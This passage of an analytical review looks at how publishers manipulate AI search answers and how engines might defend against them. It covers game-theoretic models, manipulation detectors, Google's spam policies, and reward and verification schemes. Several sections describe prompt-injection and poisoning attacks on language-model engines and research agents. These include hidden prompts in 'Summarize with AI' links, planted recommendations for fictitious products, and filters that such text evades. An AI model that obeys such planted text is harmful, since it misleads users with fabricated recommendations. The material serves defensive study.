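Publishers meet more than once, so each can threaten to retaliate. Suppose both refrain until one manipulates, and from then on both manipulate forever. The first to break the truce gains 0.20 in that round (0.70 − 0.50) and loses 0.125 in every later round (0.50 − 0.375). Whether this is worthwhile depends on δ, the value a publisher places on a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Hu shows that restraint can last if

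δ ≥ (p − 2c) / (p + (1 − β)p²),

which is 0.62 in this example. A milder threat needs more patience. If the rival retaliates only once and then forgives, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1 − 2c/p, or 0.80.

Hu proves that making each attack less likely to succeed doesn't always lead to fewer attacks. In the next table, c is still 0.05, β is still 0.4, and both publishers have a δ of 0.60.

| Success rate (p) | Gain from breaking the truce | Loss in each later round | δ needed | Does restraint last? |
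|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.40 | 0.293 | 0.58 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.62 | No |
| 20% | 0.05 | 0.062 | 0.45 | Yes |

When manipulation succeeds 90% of the time, both publishers stay honest because they fear that manipulating against each other would ruin the market for both. A defence that cuts the success rate to 50% makes that outcome bearable, so they start manipulating. Cutting the rate to 20% makes them honest again, because manipulation is then barely profitable.

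The last step works only because the cost stays the same. If the cost also falls, to 0.02 at a 20% success rate, restraint needs a δ of 0.71 and fails again. If manipulation costs nothing, every cut in the success rate makes restraint harder. Raising the cost always makes restraint easier in this model. In the middle row, an increase from 0.05 to 0.06 is enough to sustain it.

Real costs may be very low. Hu compares published costs of $15 to $450 for running such attacks with the profit at stake. For a group of queries worth $100,000 per round, a $15 attack costs 0.00015 of that amount.

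However, attacks can increase without causing more harm. If both publishers attempt manipulation and each has a 20% chance of success, both succeed only 4% of the time, compared with 81% when each has a 90% chance. Designers who can't prevent the attempts therefore still have good reason to lower their success rate.

Hu also describes a "futile defense region". If attackers can choose the strength of their attacks, capping the success rate has no effect unless the cap is below the rate they would choose anyway. In the example above, they would choose 56%, so a cap of 80% would change nothing. This part of the argument is weaker because it assumes that both publishers always have the same success rate. Under Hu's own formulas for unequal rivals, a publisher with a fixed cost always earns more by raising its rate, so it would not stop at 56%. The argument is more plausible if stronger attacks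 cost more.

The model also makes restraint easier by assuming that each publisher can see whether the other manipulated. Real publishers see only citations, traffic and answers, which also change by chance. ErgoChair could lose its place in an answer by chance, blame its rival and retaliate, starting an escalation that neither intended. Hu expects such noise to make restraint harder.

The truce also holds only if the publisher most tempted to break it keeps to it, such as one that has cheaper methods or cares less about the future. Threats of lasting retaliation do little to deter a publisher that plans to abandon its account, and many accounts in the Chinese network lasted only a season or two.

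## Can detection and penalties work without harming honest pages?

In Hu's model, raising the cost of manipulation always makes restraint easier, and penalties are an obvious way to raise it. An engine can demote or remove pages it classifies as manipulative, or apply stricter standards to every page. But it can't observe publishers' intentions, so any of these measures will also affect some honest publishers.

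### Who pays for a stricter rule

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this side effect. They define the "social burden" of a rule as

the average, over everyone who deserves to pass, of the lowest cost of passing.

Milli and colleagues prove that when a decision-maker gains accuracy by anticipating gaming, the social burden, meaning the effort deserving people must make to pass, also rises. Anyone who passes without making a change adds nothing to this burden. The proof assumes that looking more qualified always takes more effort, so any rule is equivalent to a threshold on a single scale. Gaming lets in people who started below the threshold, so the decision-maker gains by raising it. Everyone who deserves to pass but starts below the new threshold then has to make more effort.

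In the earlier example of a quality bar, making a chair page look one point better cost $1, a citation was worth $2, and the engine had to set its bar at 7 to cite only pages above 5. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and small publishers, who have no GEO budget, pay $3 per point because the work takes them longer.

| Bar | Large publishers' weak pages that get in | Burden on large publishers | Burden on small publishers | Small publishers' good pages kept out |
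|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | $0 | $0 | 0% |
| 6 | 20% | $0.10 | $0.30 | 7% |
| 7 | 0% | $0.40 | $1.20 | 27% |

The bar at 7 sorts the large publishers' pages perfectly. A citation is also worth $2 to a small publisher, but $2 buys it only two-thirds of a point, so its good pages between 5 and about 6.3 still fall short of the bar. Milli and colleagues show that if two groups are equally good but one pays κ times as much for each change, the gap between their burdens is κ − 1 times the burden on the group with lower costs. Here κ is 3, so the gap is twice the large publishers' burden, and raising the bar cannot shrink it.

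Small publishers can also lose out when their costs are the same but their pages look worse. Milli and colleagues give the example of an employer who counts grammatical errors in job applications. Careless applicants make more errors, but so do careful non-native speakers, so the employer underrates the second group. A workshop that makes excellent chairs but describes them in clumsy English has the same problem.

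Milli and colleagues recommend a bar between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximizes accuracy, such as 6 in this example. A company running an answer engine has limited reason to follow this advice, because publishers bear the burden and the company notices only the good pages it loses. The measure may overstate the harm, since it counts all spending as a burden, including any that makes a page more useful.

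### Training a detector on pairs of pages

An engine could avoid raising the bar for everyone if it could tell which pages somebody had manipulated. Chu and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether this is possible, and used it to develop the detector with which they later estimated how common GEO is. The benchmark contains 3,200 texts on 400 questions about health, finance, technology and travel. The 1,200 clean texts consist of three for each question: a page from before October 2022, a copy with its grammar and phrasing polished by a language model, and a new article that a model wrote from a summary of the page. They made the other 2,000 texts with eight kinds of optimization, which ranged from adding statistics to inserting instructions for the engine's model. Two kinds were deliberately subtle, and for another, people made the edits by hand.

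The main score, F1, combines precision (the share of flagged pages that somebody had optimized) with recall (the share of optimized pages that the detector flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Most of the test pages were optimized, so a detector that flags every page scores 0.770, where a perfect score is 1. ModernBERT, a small language model, scored 0.862 with ordinary training and 0.944 with what Chu and colleagues call intervention-paired training.

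The paired method adds two requirements. The model must score the optimized version of a page higher than the original by a set margin, and it must score the polished version close to the original. Both pages in a pair have the same original author and subject, so the model can't use those to tell them apart and has to learn what the edit changed.

### Honest pages flagged per 1,000

The detector's tendency to mistake AI writing for optimization was worse before the paired training. ModernBERT's false-positive rate was then 0.263 higher for clean pages written by AI than for those written by people. Paired training cut the gap to 0.108. The scores that Chu and colleagues report imply the following numbers of false alarms per 1,000 clean pages:

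| Detector | F1 | AI-written pages | Human-written pages | All clean pages in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.880 | 625 | 67 | 253 |
| Pangram | 0.876 | 808 | 42 | 297 |
| ModernBERT, ordinary training | 0.862 | 275 | 13 | 100 |
| ModernBERT, paired training | 0.944 | 117 | 8 | 44 |

The human-written group includes pages that AI had polished, and AI wrote a third of the clean pages in the test. Pangram is a commercial detector of AI text, so it is designed to flag AI-written pages. The word-frequency detector had a higher F1 score than ModernBERT with ordinary training but wrongly flagged two and a half times as many clean pages, which shows why F1 is a poor guide to harm.

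False alarms also make up a larger share of the flags when few pages are optimized. The detector flagged 8.9% of search-result pages, and correcting for its error rates in this test gave an estimated optimized share of 5.1%. Of every 1,000 pages, it would then flag 47 of the 51 optimized ones and 42 of the other 949, so nearly half of the flagged pages would be clean. With the error rates from the paper's other test, which had no clean pages written by AI, only about one flag in nine would be wrong.

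In the worse case, an engine that removed every flagged page would remove almost as many clean pages as optimized ones. That would help users only if leaving an optimized page in the results did at least about as much damage as removing a clean one.

### Optimized pages that are honest

A detector can correctly flag a page as optimized even when the page is honest. Chu and colleagues label a page by whether somebody optimized it, and they count citing sources, adding statistics and using simpler language as optimization. Wen and colleagues point out that benign and malicious publishers both want exposure but differ in whether they keep to the truth. A detector could therefore flag ErgoChair's page whether its lumbar-support measurement is real or invented.

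Suppose 100 of 1,000 chair pages are optimized, and 60 of them contain honest improvements while 40 contain made-up claims. Another 50 pages make false claims but aren't optimized. A perfect detector of optimization would flag 60 honest pages and miss 50 of the 90 dishonest ones.

If flags led to penalties, publishers would have a reason to leave out sources and measurements that readers want. Firms with larger budgets could pay for edits that are harder to detect. With ordinary training, ModernBERT caught only 44% of the pages that people had optimized by hand, and GPTZero, another commercial AI-text detector, caught 7%. In a harder task, where the detector also had to name the kind of optimization, paired training raised the share of hand-optimized pages it correctly identified from 33% to 76%. But the training data included examples of each kind, and GEO firms can invent new kinds.

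Chu and colleagues intend their detector for transparency and risk analysis and say it should not trigger automatic blocking. They also audited the sources that flagged pages cite, which seems closer to a test of honesty. Of 6,663 citations, 69% received a low rating for verifiability. However, a source such as a forum post gets that rating if its publisher has limited accountability, even when anyone can read it. They audited only flagged pages, so it's unclear whether 69% is unusual. A small chair maker that cites its customers' forum posts would also do badly on this measure.

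### What defences cost a research agent

Planted recommendations for things that do not exist are a clearer target, because nobody has an honest reason to write them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested defences against such text on pages the public can edit, such as forum threads and wikis. They studied three open-source research agents, AI systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations, and changed the text on its way to the agents without publishing anything false on the web.

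In the basic test, agents that received the altered text named the fictitious item in 38–51% of their reports, depending on the agent. The rate also varied by topic, and one agent always named a fake roadside-assistance service but never a fake cryptocurrency. The researchers suggest that the model needed stronger evidence before naming an unknown cryptocurrency. This is a useful defence, but an honest new company could be held to the same standard.

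Zhang and colleagues' simplest defence was to block eight sites that rely on user contributions. Across 176 questions, one agent then used an average of 10.2 sources instead of 12.5, and an AI judge's rating of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers write in their abstract that blocking degrades the reports, but the rating fell by less than 1%. They warn that the rating mostly reflects how well the model writes, and that their measure of source diversity doesn't fully capture what first-hand accounts add. Blocking also makes the agent ignore everything that honest contributors write on the blocked sites, and it does nothing about editable sites that aren't on the list.

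A more selective defence is to screen each piece of text before the agent uses it. Having a language model check only text from user-contributed sites would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, while checking every source would add 33–61%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often such a check would be right.

Filters based on perplexity usually remove text that a language model finds hard to predict, because some attacks consist of near-gibberish. In a test of these filters' accuracy, the planted recommendations were easier to predict than ordinary forum posts, so such a filter would tend to discard honest posts and keep the planted ones.

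Reversing the filter to remove the smoothest text would not help much. In the comparison of 300 altered and 300 honest snippets, the scores overlapped heavily. If the scores follow a bell curve, a reversed filter that caught half of the altered snippets would also discard about 31% of the honest ones. It would also work against the preference for predictable text that Ma and colleagues found in AI Overviews.

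The last defence was to look for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with the report the agent had written for the same question from unaltered text. Average similarity was 0.86–0.89, compared with 0.72–0.80 for pairs of clean reports that answered different questions on the same topic. They conclude that manipulated reports don't stand out. Two clean reports on the same question would make a better comparison, since reports on different questions would be less alike anyway. The conclusion is still plausible, because a planted recommendation may change only a sentence or two of a long report.

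### Google's spam policies

Google's definition of spam includes "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search." Google's *Latest documentation updates* dates this clarification to May 15, 2026, the day its guide to AI features appeared. Google looks for violations with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results.

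Many of the rules depend on why a publisher made a page and whether the page helps readers. Google's guide encourages first-hand reviews, clear headings and useful images. It treats rewriting text for AI systems as unnecessary but not as spam. Creating a separate page for every way of asking a question breaks the rules if the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. ErgoChair might publish pages about back pain, tall users and small rooms to help its customers or to flood the results, and the pages could look much the same in either case. Judging pages by their purpose avoids punishing optimization itself, but Google has to infer the publisher's motive.

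Penalties are safer when they target something that honest publishers have little reason to do. For example, white text on a white background is invisible to readers, but a search engine can read it. Google still has to make exceptions for menus that expand when a reader clicks and for text meant for screen readers. In another clear case, which Wen and colleagues cite from a Microsoft report, "Summarize with AI" links contained hidden prompts designed to make assistants recommend particular companies. An engine can punish these tricks severely with little risk to honest pages, but doing so does not address listicles in which publishers openly rank themselves first.

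Outsiders struggle to tell how Google applies the policy to AI answers. Google ran a spam update to its ranking systems from June 24 to June 26, 2026. Search Engine Journal's *Google Finishes Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update* (2026) reports that Google announced no new policies with it, and according to PPC Land (2026), Google did not disclose which kinds of spam the update targeted. Another update followed on August 18–21. A publisher that lost citations in late June could not easily tell whether the cause was the update, a rival's edit or normal variation in AI answers.

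Google's policy on site reputation includes more safeguards. The policy covers outside content that a site hosts mainly so the content can benefit from the site's ranking. A human reviewer considers whether the host site exercises editorial control. For example, Google is unlikely to act against a freelancer's cooking articles on a news site if the site edits them and takes responsibility for them, even if they contain affiliate links. The site's owner receives a notice and can appeal, and eligible sites can later take a dispute to mediation.

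In August 2026, Google changed how it enforces this policy in the European Economic Area. It may now rank the pages there separately from the rest of the host site instead of penalizing them, though it may still penalize them in results elsewhere. Separate ranking removes the advantage that the content gained from its host without adding a punishment, so a mistake should do less damage to an honest page.

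The change also lets researchers measure that damage, because the same page can now face a penalty in one region and not in another. They could compare its visibility in both regions before and after the policy changed. The share of penalized sites that win their appeals would also be useful, although it would miss small publishers without the time to appeal.

### Regulation, labels and audits

Chinese authorities and state media have also put pressure on GEO firms, through the March 2026 consumer-rights broadcast and the internet regulator's later bulletin. Wen and colleagues cite a 2026 Chinese case, listed in the OECD's AI Incident Monitor, in which language models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products. The promotional network that Tang and colleagues tracked moved away from rankings after the broadcast, so a rule against rankings would miss much of its newer output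 and catch honest reviewers who rank products they have tested.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to label paid advertisements clearly. Wen and colleagues want policymakers to extend this principle to AI answers. The engine would show a label when a source it relied on has an obvious commercial connection, such as an affiliate link or a sponsorship tag in the page's code. They would rather miss some connections than mislabel honest sources. They also recommend testing the labels on users and explaining that a commercial connection does not make a claim wrong.

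This proposal is weak because many of the signals depend on publishers disclosing their connections. Google tells site owners to tag paid links as "sponsored" or "nofollow". A chair reviewer who uses the "sponsored" tag could trigger a label, while ErgoChair's untagged listicle would not. If readers trust labelled sources less, the label would hurt the more honest publisher. Wen and colleagues recognize a similar problem in the current market, where hidden promotion can outperform open advertising. They therefore also want engines to demote sources that conceal commercial influence, but engines would still need a way to identify those sources without accusing honest publishers.

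An auditor can measure a policy's effects without deciding which publishers are honest. Wen and colleagues propose sending a varied set of questions to several engines every day for two weeks, then weekly, and recording which sites the engines cite. An auditor could use these records to check whether small or independent sites lose citations after a policy change. The researchers estimate that an audit would cost roughly $50–$300.

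Auditors would need many questions to separate a policy's effect from ordinary variation. When Wen and colleagues reworded 30 questions without changing their meaning, the Gemini models they tested cited a different set of sites every time. The cost estimate also assumes that auditors use the companies' programming interfaces, which may not give the same answers as the consumer products. Sending automated queries to Google Search without permission violates its spam policies. This rule restricts both GEO firms that test their edits on Google and independent researchers who want to check how Google treats honest sites.

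Wen and colleagues suggest giving auditors controlled access, modelled on the supervised testing programmes that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. They also want regulators to make engines disclose, in general terms, which sources are eligible and how the engine filters them. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues argued that secrecy is not a robust defence against gaming, so general disclosure may give manipulators little they could not learn by testing. Disclosure would also help a small publisher work out whether a filter had excluded its page, which the publisher needs to know before challenging the decision.

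## Can an engine reward honest improvement instead?

Penalties can discourage tricks, but they give an honest publisher no reason to improve its page. An engine could also reward improvement. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* gives the most detailed plan for doing so, the verifiable-content reward (VCR). Xu and colleagues designed it after simulating a contest between a publisher who rewrites pages and an engine that keeps updating its defence.

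### Five rounds of rewriting against a warning

In the simulation, a language model answers each shopping question from five pages. A publisher controls some of the pages and rewrites them with AutoGEO, the method from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*. The engine compares the old and new versions, works out what the publisher seems to be doing and labels the suspicious pages. It also moves those pages down the list that the model reads and warns the model about optimized pages. The publisher rewrites again with this defence in mind, and the simulation runs for five rounds.

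The warning soon lost its effect. After the early rounds, the rewritten pages were worse than the originals, and the answers remained worse than those written from unedited pages. By the fifth round, a page about the video games ARK and Roblox advertised "over 100 unique dinosaurs", and a checking model found four to six claims on it that the original did not support. The rewriting model invented them despite instructions to preserve the facts.

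### Why the engine may stop penalizing manipulation

Xu and colleagues describe the contest as a repeated Stackelberg game in which the publisher moves first, whereas in strategic classification the designer moves first. The publisher rewrites its pages knowing the engine's defence from the previous round. The engine sees each page before and after the rewrite but not the publisher's strategy, so it has to infer it before setting a new defence.

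Each page i has a quality q and a level of manipulation m, which stands for text that is there only to attract citations. The engine gives the page a value

v = βq − αm + b,

where β is the weight on quality, α is the strength of the penalty and b covers everything else. A softmax rule then divides the citations among the pages in proportion to e^v. If two pages differ only in that one has m = 1 and the other has m = 0, a penalty of α = 0.5 reduces the first page's share from 50% to 38%.

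A stronger penalty isn't always better for the engine, because good pages may have the same features as manipulated ones. A careful chair maker and a GEO firm might both add a table of measurements, for example. For small penalties, the engine's loss is approximately

L(α) = constant − Bα + ½Qα² + μβρσ_qσ_m α + ½γα².

B is the visibility that the publisher's pages lose per unit of penalty at first, and Q describes how this effect changes as the penalty grows. The next term is the harm from suppressing good pages. It depends on how much the engine cares about such mistakes (μ), on how widely quality and manipulation vary (σ_q and σ_m) and on the correlation between them (ρ). The last term is a general cost of strong defences. Setting the slope of L to zero gives the best penalty:

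α* = (B − μβρσ_qσ_m) / (Q + γ), or zero if this is negative.

For example, if B = 0.3, μβσ_qσ_m = 0.5 and Q + γ = 1, the best penalty is 0.3 when quality and manipulation are uncorrelated, 0.15 when their correlation is 0.3, and zero once the correlation reaches 0.6. In general, the penalty reaches zero when the correlation is B/(μβσ_qσ_m). A correlation can't exceed 1, so an engine that gives little weight to the harm of suppressing good pages may never reach this threshold. The result also assumes that only the correlation changes, but a real change in how publishers write would probably change B as well.

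Even a penalty above zero can have little effect. In the model, its effect is proportional to the product of α, how accurately the engine has inferred the publisher's strategy, and how heavily the publisher has manipulated its pages. If each falls by a fifth, the effect falls by almost half.

Xu and colleagues argue that the contest can end in an "inert" outcome, where the engine barely penalizes manipulation, the publisher has no worthwhile improvements left to make, and the benefit of tidier formatting cancels out the harm from invented claims. Neither side then gains by doing better. But their proof assumes all three conditions, so it doesn't show that publishers will reach this point. In the formula for v, citations always rise with quality and never with manipulation, which appears only with a minus sign. The evidence that publishers drift towards manipulation therefore comes from the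 simulation, not the theorems.

### How the credit works

VCR still counts rewriting against a page but offsets this with credit for useful facts. In Xu and colleagues' example, a seller rewrites a page about earphones. The new version highlights three facts that the engine can check against the old one: an eight-hour battery life, sweat resistance and the weight of each earbud. It also calls the earphones "expert-recommended" and "industry-leading", which the old version does not support.

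A language model compares the two versions and counts the supported facts that have become easier to find, so n = 3 here. The page earns

credit = λ × min(cap, credit per fact × n),

where λ sets the overall strength of the reward. The cap limits what a publisher can gain by listing ever more facts. The two boasts earn nothing.

The engine also learns to recognize the publisher's rewriting. A language model describes the differences between old and new versions, turns them into general rules, merges similar rules and discards ordinary writing advice. AutoGEO uses the same procedure to learn what engines favor, and VCR uses it to learn how publishers rewrite pages to gain that favor. A page's suspicion score is how closely it matches these rules, on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplied by the size of its recent edit.

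The engine subtracts the credit from the suspicion score and puts the pages with the lowest totals first. Suppose the earphone page matches the rules at 0.5 and its edit size is 0.4, so its suspicion score is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. With a credit of 0.08 per fact and a cap of 0.30, its three facts earn 0.24 and its total is −0.04. A rival page with a similar edit that added only boasts stays at 0.20, and an unedited page scores 0. The model therefore reads the earphone page first, the unedited page second and the rival page last. The engine removes none of them, and the model may still cite the rival page if that page has evidence the others lack.

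The order of the pages matters because Chen and Koudas found that citations follow the engine's own ranking, which almost never returns the pages that Google or Bing would. When Xu and colleagues gave the model the same information about supported facts as text, without reordering the pages, the outcome was no better than with the warning alone.

The credit adds a term λn to the formula for v. If making n facts prominent costs the publisher ½hn², the publisher gains λn − ½hn², which is highest at n = λ/h. The benefit to users is proportional to n, and therefore to λ. The publisher's own gain is λ²/(2h), which is tiny when λ is small. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that a small credit helps users while leaving publishers almost unaffected. The proof assumes that supported facts are useful to readers and unrelated to manipulation. In their data, the correlation between supported facts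 and manipulation was between −0.05 and 0.1. But the proof covers only small changes around a point where both sides have settled, and it does not establish an equilibrium for publishers who can rewrite their pages however they like.

### VCR against warnings, removal and phrase filtering

The researchers tested VCR on shopping, general and research questions, with up to 1,000 queries in each set. They used three small models as engines: Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They compared VCR with the warning, with removing every page that had a suspicion score above 0.45, and with a filter for 24 phrases such as "expert-curated".

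Their scores depend on the visibility g of the publisher's pages, which measures how much of the answer cites them and how early. Write g₀ for visibility before any rewriting, g_a for visibility after rewriting with no defence, and g_d for visibility after rewriting with the defence switched on. Then

rollback = (g_a − g_d) / g_a,

exposure change = (g_d − g₀) / g₀,

Net = rollback + exposure change.

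Rollback is meant to represent the interests of users and the engine, and exposure change is meant to represent those of publishers. The table gives the results, in percentage points, for shopping questions with Gemini after five rounds. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Defence | Rollback | Exposure change | Net | Effect of rewriting on visibility with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
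| Warning | 2.7 | −2.0 | 0.7 | 1% higher |
| Removal | 50.2 | −50.8 | −0.6 | 1% lower |
| Phrase filtering | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1% lower |
| VCR | 14.4 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 19% higher |

VCR had the highest Net in all nine combinations of engine and question set, and it beat the best alternative by 12.1 points on average. On shopping questions, it also stayed ahead when the publisher replaced AutoGEO with any of four other rewriting methods, and when the publisher rewrote the best, middling or worst of the five pages.

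### What the headline score measures

Putting the two parts of Net over a common base gives

Net = (g_d/g₀) × (1 − g₀/g_a).

The first factor is positive as long as the pages have any visibility. The sign of Net therefore depends only on the second factor, which is positive when rewriting raises visibility *without* a defence. Removal's score in the table could not have been positive, regardless of its effect, because the rewritten pages it was tested on were slightly less visible than the originals.

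When rewriting does raise visibility, Net also increases with g_d, so weakening the defence improves the score. With no defence, VCR's own rewritten pages would have had a rollback of zero and an exposure change of 19.4, giving a Net of 19.4, compared with 16.6 under VCR. Net would have been higher without a defence in all nine combinations, because VCR always reduced the visibility of pages that had gained from rewriting.

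This comparison is unfair to VCR in one respect. The publisher might not have written those pages without the credit, and they may have become 19% more visible because they were better. But they may instead have been more persuasive without being better, and Net does not distinguish between the two cases. Martinez advises against rewarding any citation metric without also requiring factual support, which is good advice for scoring defences too.

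Xu and colleagues also found that Net turned negative when they kept the credit but dropped the suspicion penalty. They explain that the publisher was collecting credit without facing a defence. But under the formula, a negative Net means that the rewritten pages were less visible than the originals, even without the penalty.

Publishers lost some exposure under VCR in eight of the nine combinations, by up to 4.8 points, so it wasn't a win for them. Xu and colleagues describe it as a win for both sides, but they count any exposure change within five points of zero as no change. On general questions with Gemini, the 95% confidence interval for the change ran from −4.7 to −2.1. These losses are small, and publishers lost far more under removal in most of the tests.

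Direct ratings of quality are more informative than Net, and they show much smaller gains. On shopping questions, a language model rated the rewritten pages at 0.760 out of 1 under VCR, 0.741 under removal and 0.724 under the warning. The pages scored 0.820 for factual accuracy under VCR and 0.788 under removal. The finished answers scored 0.520 under VCR and 0.515 under removal, so very little of the improvement in the pages carried over to the answers. Xu and colleagues give no margins of error for these ratings. In a separate test, where the engine searched several times before answering, answers scored 0.600 under VCR, 0.584 with no defence and 0.578 with the warning.

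### Attempts to cheat

A publisher might try to back up invented claims with its own evidence. In one trial, the publisher created a "support page" for its inventions, and the engine missed many of them when it checked rewrites against that page. The engine also gave the rewrites almost no credit, presumably because the support page left out the ordinary facts that would have earned it. The old version of the rewritten page is a safer reference because the publisher can't change the engine's saved copy.

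The researchers also compared kinds of content that an engine might reward. The engine could verify most of the plain facts that publishers added, but it couldn't verify most of their appeals to authority, so rewarding those appeals would have encouraged fake sources.

In a third trial, the publisher knew the VCR rule and tried to exploit it. Net fell but remained well above its level under the warning. Given what Net measures, this shows that the publisher could still write pages the engine's model tended to cite, but not whether those pages were honest.

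### Honest pages that earn nothing

VCR can give a page credit only when the engine has an earlier version of it. Xu and colleagues cite research from 2003 and 2004 in which about 40% of pages changed within a week and about 8% were new. They say that a new page earns no credit but still faces the suspicion penalty. However, their algorithm multiplies suspicion by the size of the last edit, which it counts as zero if the engine hasn't observed one, so a new page has a suspicion score of zero. A GEO firm could then avoid the penalty by publishing a new listicle instead of editing an old one, as the Chinese promotional network already does. Only the general warning to the model would still apply.

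A claim supported by the old version of a page can also be false. If ErgoChair's original page contained an invented lumbar-support measurement, ErgoChair would earn credit for moving it to the top. But it would earn no credit for testing its chair for the first time and adding a real measurement, because the old page doesn't include that measurement. If the engine updated its reference copy after each edit, the real measurement would count as supported next time, but so would an invented one.

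The suspicion rules can make this worse. By the fifth round on research questions, the engine's top three signs of manipulation included factual, accurate, specific and verifiable information. Adding a true and precise new measurement would match that sign and receive no credit to offset the penalty, so it could lower the page's ranking.

Pages that were clear from the start also earn nothing, since they have no buried facts to bring forward. A publisher could exploit this by hiding a few facts in its first version and revealing them later. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a publisher could also repeat or split facts to reach the cap. Kleinberg and Raghavan's test is that no trick may beat real work. VCR passes this test for claims absent from the old page, but not for facts that a publisher hid on purpose.

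### Checking pages against one another

An engine can check a page against other publishers' pages instead of relying on the page's history. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (Jiang, Feng and Mehta, 2025) proposes a method called Truthful Text Summarization. It randomly splits the pages for a question into two groups, drafts a summary from one group and breaks the draft into separate claims. A language model then decides whether each page in the other group supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim. The groups then swap roles, so no page influences the claims used to test it. The final answer leaves out pages that score too low.

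A page's score is how often it agrees with other pages about the same claim, minus how often its verdict on one claim matches their verdict on a different claim. The subtraction removes agreement expected by chance. Suppose half the claims are true, and one page judges 90% of all claims correctly while another judges 80% correctly. They agree on 74% of claims and would agree on 50% by chance, so the score is 0.24. A page that rejects every claim scores about zero, because its verdicts match the other pages' verdicts about as often on different claims as on the same claim.

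Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, honest and careful writing is at least as good for a publisher as any other strategy, and strictly better than writing without checking anything. They tested their method on seven pages per question, all written by a language model: five correct pages, one with a plausible falsehood and one with hidden instructions. On one set of questions, the method gave correct answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary summary and 38.6% for a summary of the claims that most pages supported. On the other set it reached 77.1%, compared with 15.6% and 38.4%. But four of the five correct pages closely paraphrased the same reference text, so they agreed with one another more than independent pages would.

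The guarantee leaves room for occasional lies. If the first page in the example reversed its verdict on a quarter of the claims, its score would fall to 0.12, still twice the researchers' threshold of 0.06. The researchers also prove a stricter result for a rule under which a page's chance of inclusion rises steadily with its score, so that each lie reduces that chance. But even this rule has no effect on a claim that no other page mentions. The method treats such a claim as an addition, not a contradiction, so the claim, like ErgoChair's invented measurement, could probably enter the answer if the rest of the page scores well.

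Groups of publishers can also defeat the method by telling the same lies, since the theory assumes that errors on different pages are independent. Jiang and colleagues suggest removing near-duplicates first, which would catch identical articles but might miss reworded ones. If ten pages make the same false claim and one accurate page contradicts them, the engine has no basis for favoring the accurate page unless it already rates that publisher as reliable. The method costs about $0.07 per question, although an engine could run it on a sample of questions and use the results to build up reputations for publishers. Nobody has tested how publishers would adapt to it over several rounds.

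### Checking pages against outside records

*GroundedGEO* (Xia, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that no defence that reads only the page can separate a true measurement from an invented one, because the two can be worded identically. Any reward for looking well supported also favours liars, who can invent as many details as they like, while honest publishers have a limited supply of facts. The paper's system therefore checks a product's claims against listing records, buyers' reviews and certification registries, and lowers the product's score for each relevant claim that these sources don't support. The system applies a penalty rather than a reward, but it uses the outside evidence that VCR lacks.

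In a test on 50 shopping queries, with reliable labels for which claims had support, the penalty cut the share of unsupported descriptions that ranked in the top three of five from 65% to 43%. The share for equally detailed descriptions with support stayed at 75%. When the researchers added records that backed up the unsupported claims, the share for those descriptions returned to 65%, although their wording hadn't changed.

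But even before the penalty, plain descriptions with no added claims reached the top three 84% of the time, so the unsupported claims weren't helping products under this scoring model. Under another model, Qwen2.5-7B, such claims raised products by roughly a third of a place on average.

Producing the labels automatically is harder. Xia and colleagues tried three language models, and none reached the level of agreement with human judges they had set in advance, which was 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The best model reached 0.44. Its mistakes mostly let false claims through, but it still achieved at least 79% of the reduction that reliable labels gave, without demoting the honest descriptions in the test. Missing records do more harm to honest publishers than these mistakes. When the researchers removed the records behind true claims, wrongful demotions rose by 31 percentage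 points. This system would have trouble distinguishing a small workshop whose chairs have no reviews or certificates from a firm that made everything up.

### Rewarding effort through citations

An engine can also use citations as a reward. The attribution rules that Dekel and colleagues compared do this, but they depend on how close a page is to the answer, whether or not the page is accurate. *Do AI Overviews Benefit Search Engines?* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead models publishers who choose how much effort to put into a page. In the model, the engine ranks pages by effort, and a citation in the AI Overview brings a page extra attention. Wu, Tang and colleagues propose setting each page's chance of citation so that the expected gain in attention is the same for every page except the lowest-ranked, which gets none.

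If all publishers have the same costs, this rule gives the engine a higher long-run profit than an AI Overview without citations. The rule is simple enough for an engine to use, but it depends on effort, which the model defines as the probability that a reader who notices a page finds it attractive enough to click. A page with a tempting false claim would therefore earn as many citations as an equally attractive page based on a month of testing chairs.

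## Do AI answers drive honest sources away, and can payment keep them?

Rewarding good pages works only if people still want to publish them. ProMarket describes two decades of search as an exchange in which publishers supplied pages and search engines sent them readers, whom the publishers turned into advertising income, subscriptions or recognition. An AI answer can use a page without sending its publisher any readers. If AI answers reduce visits, publishers that need readers have the most reason to leave, while those that only want their claims repeated can stay.

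### How many clicks disappear

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), an observational study of a panel of Google users, found that people clicked a search result on 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview and on 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source inside the overview on 1% of those visits. The overviews may not explain the whole difference, because Google chooses which searches get one, and many of those may be questions that people would have settled without clicking even if there were no overview.

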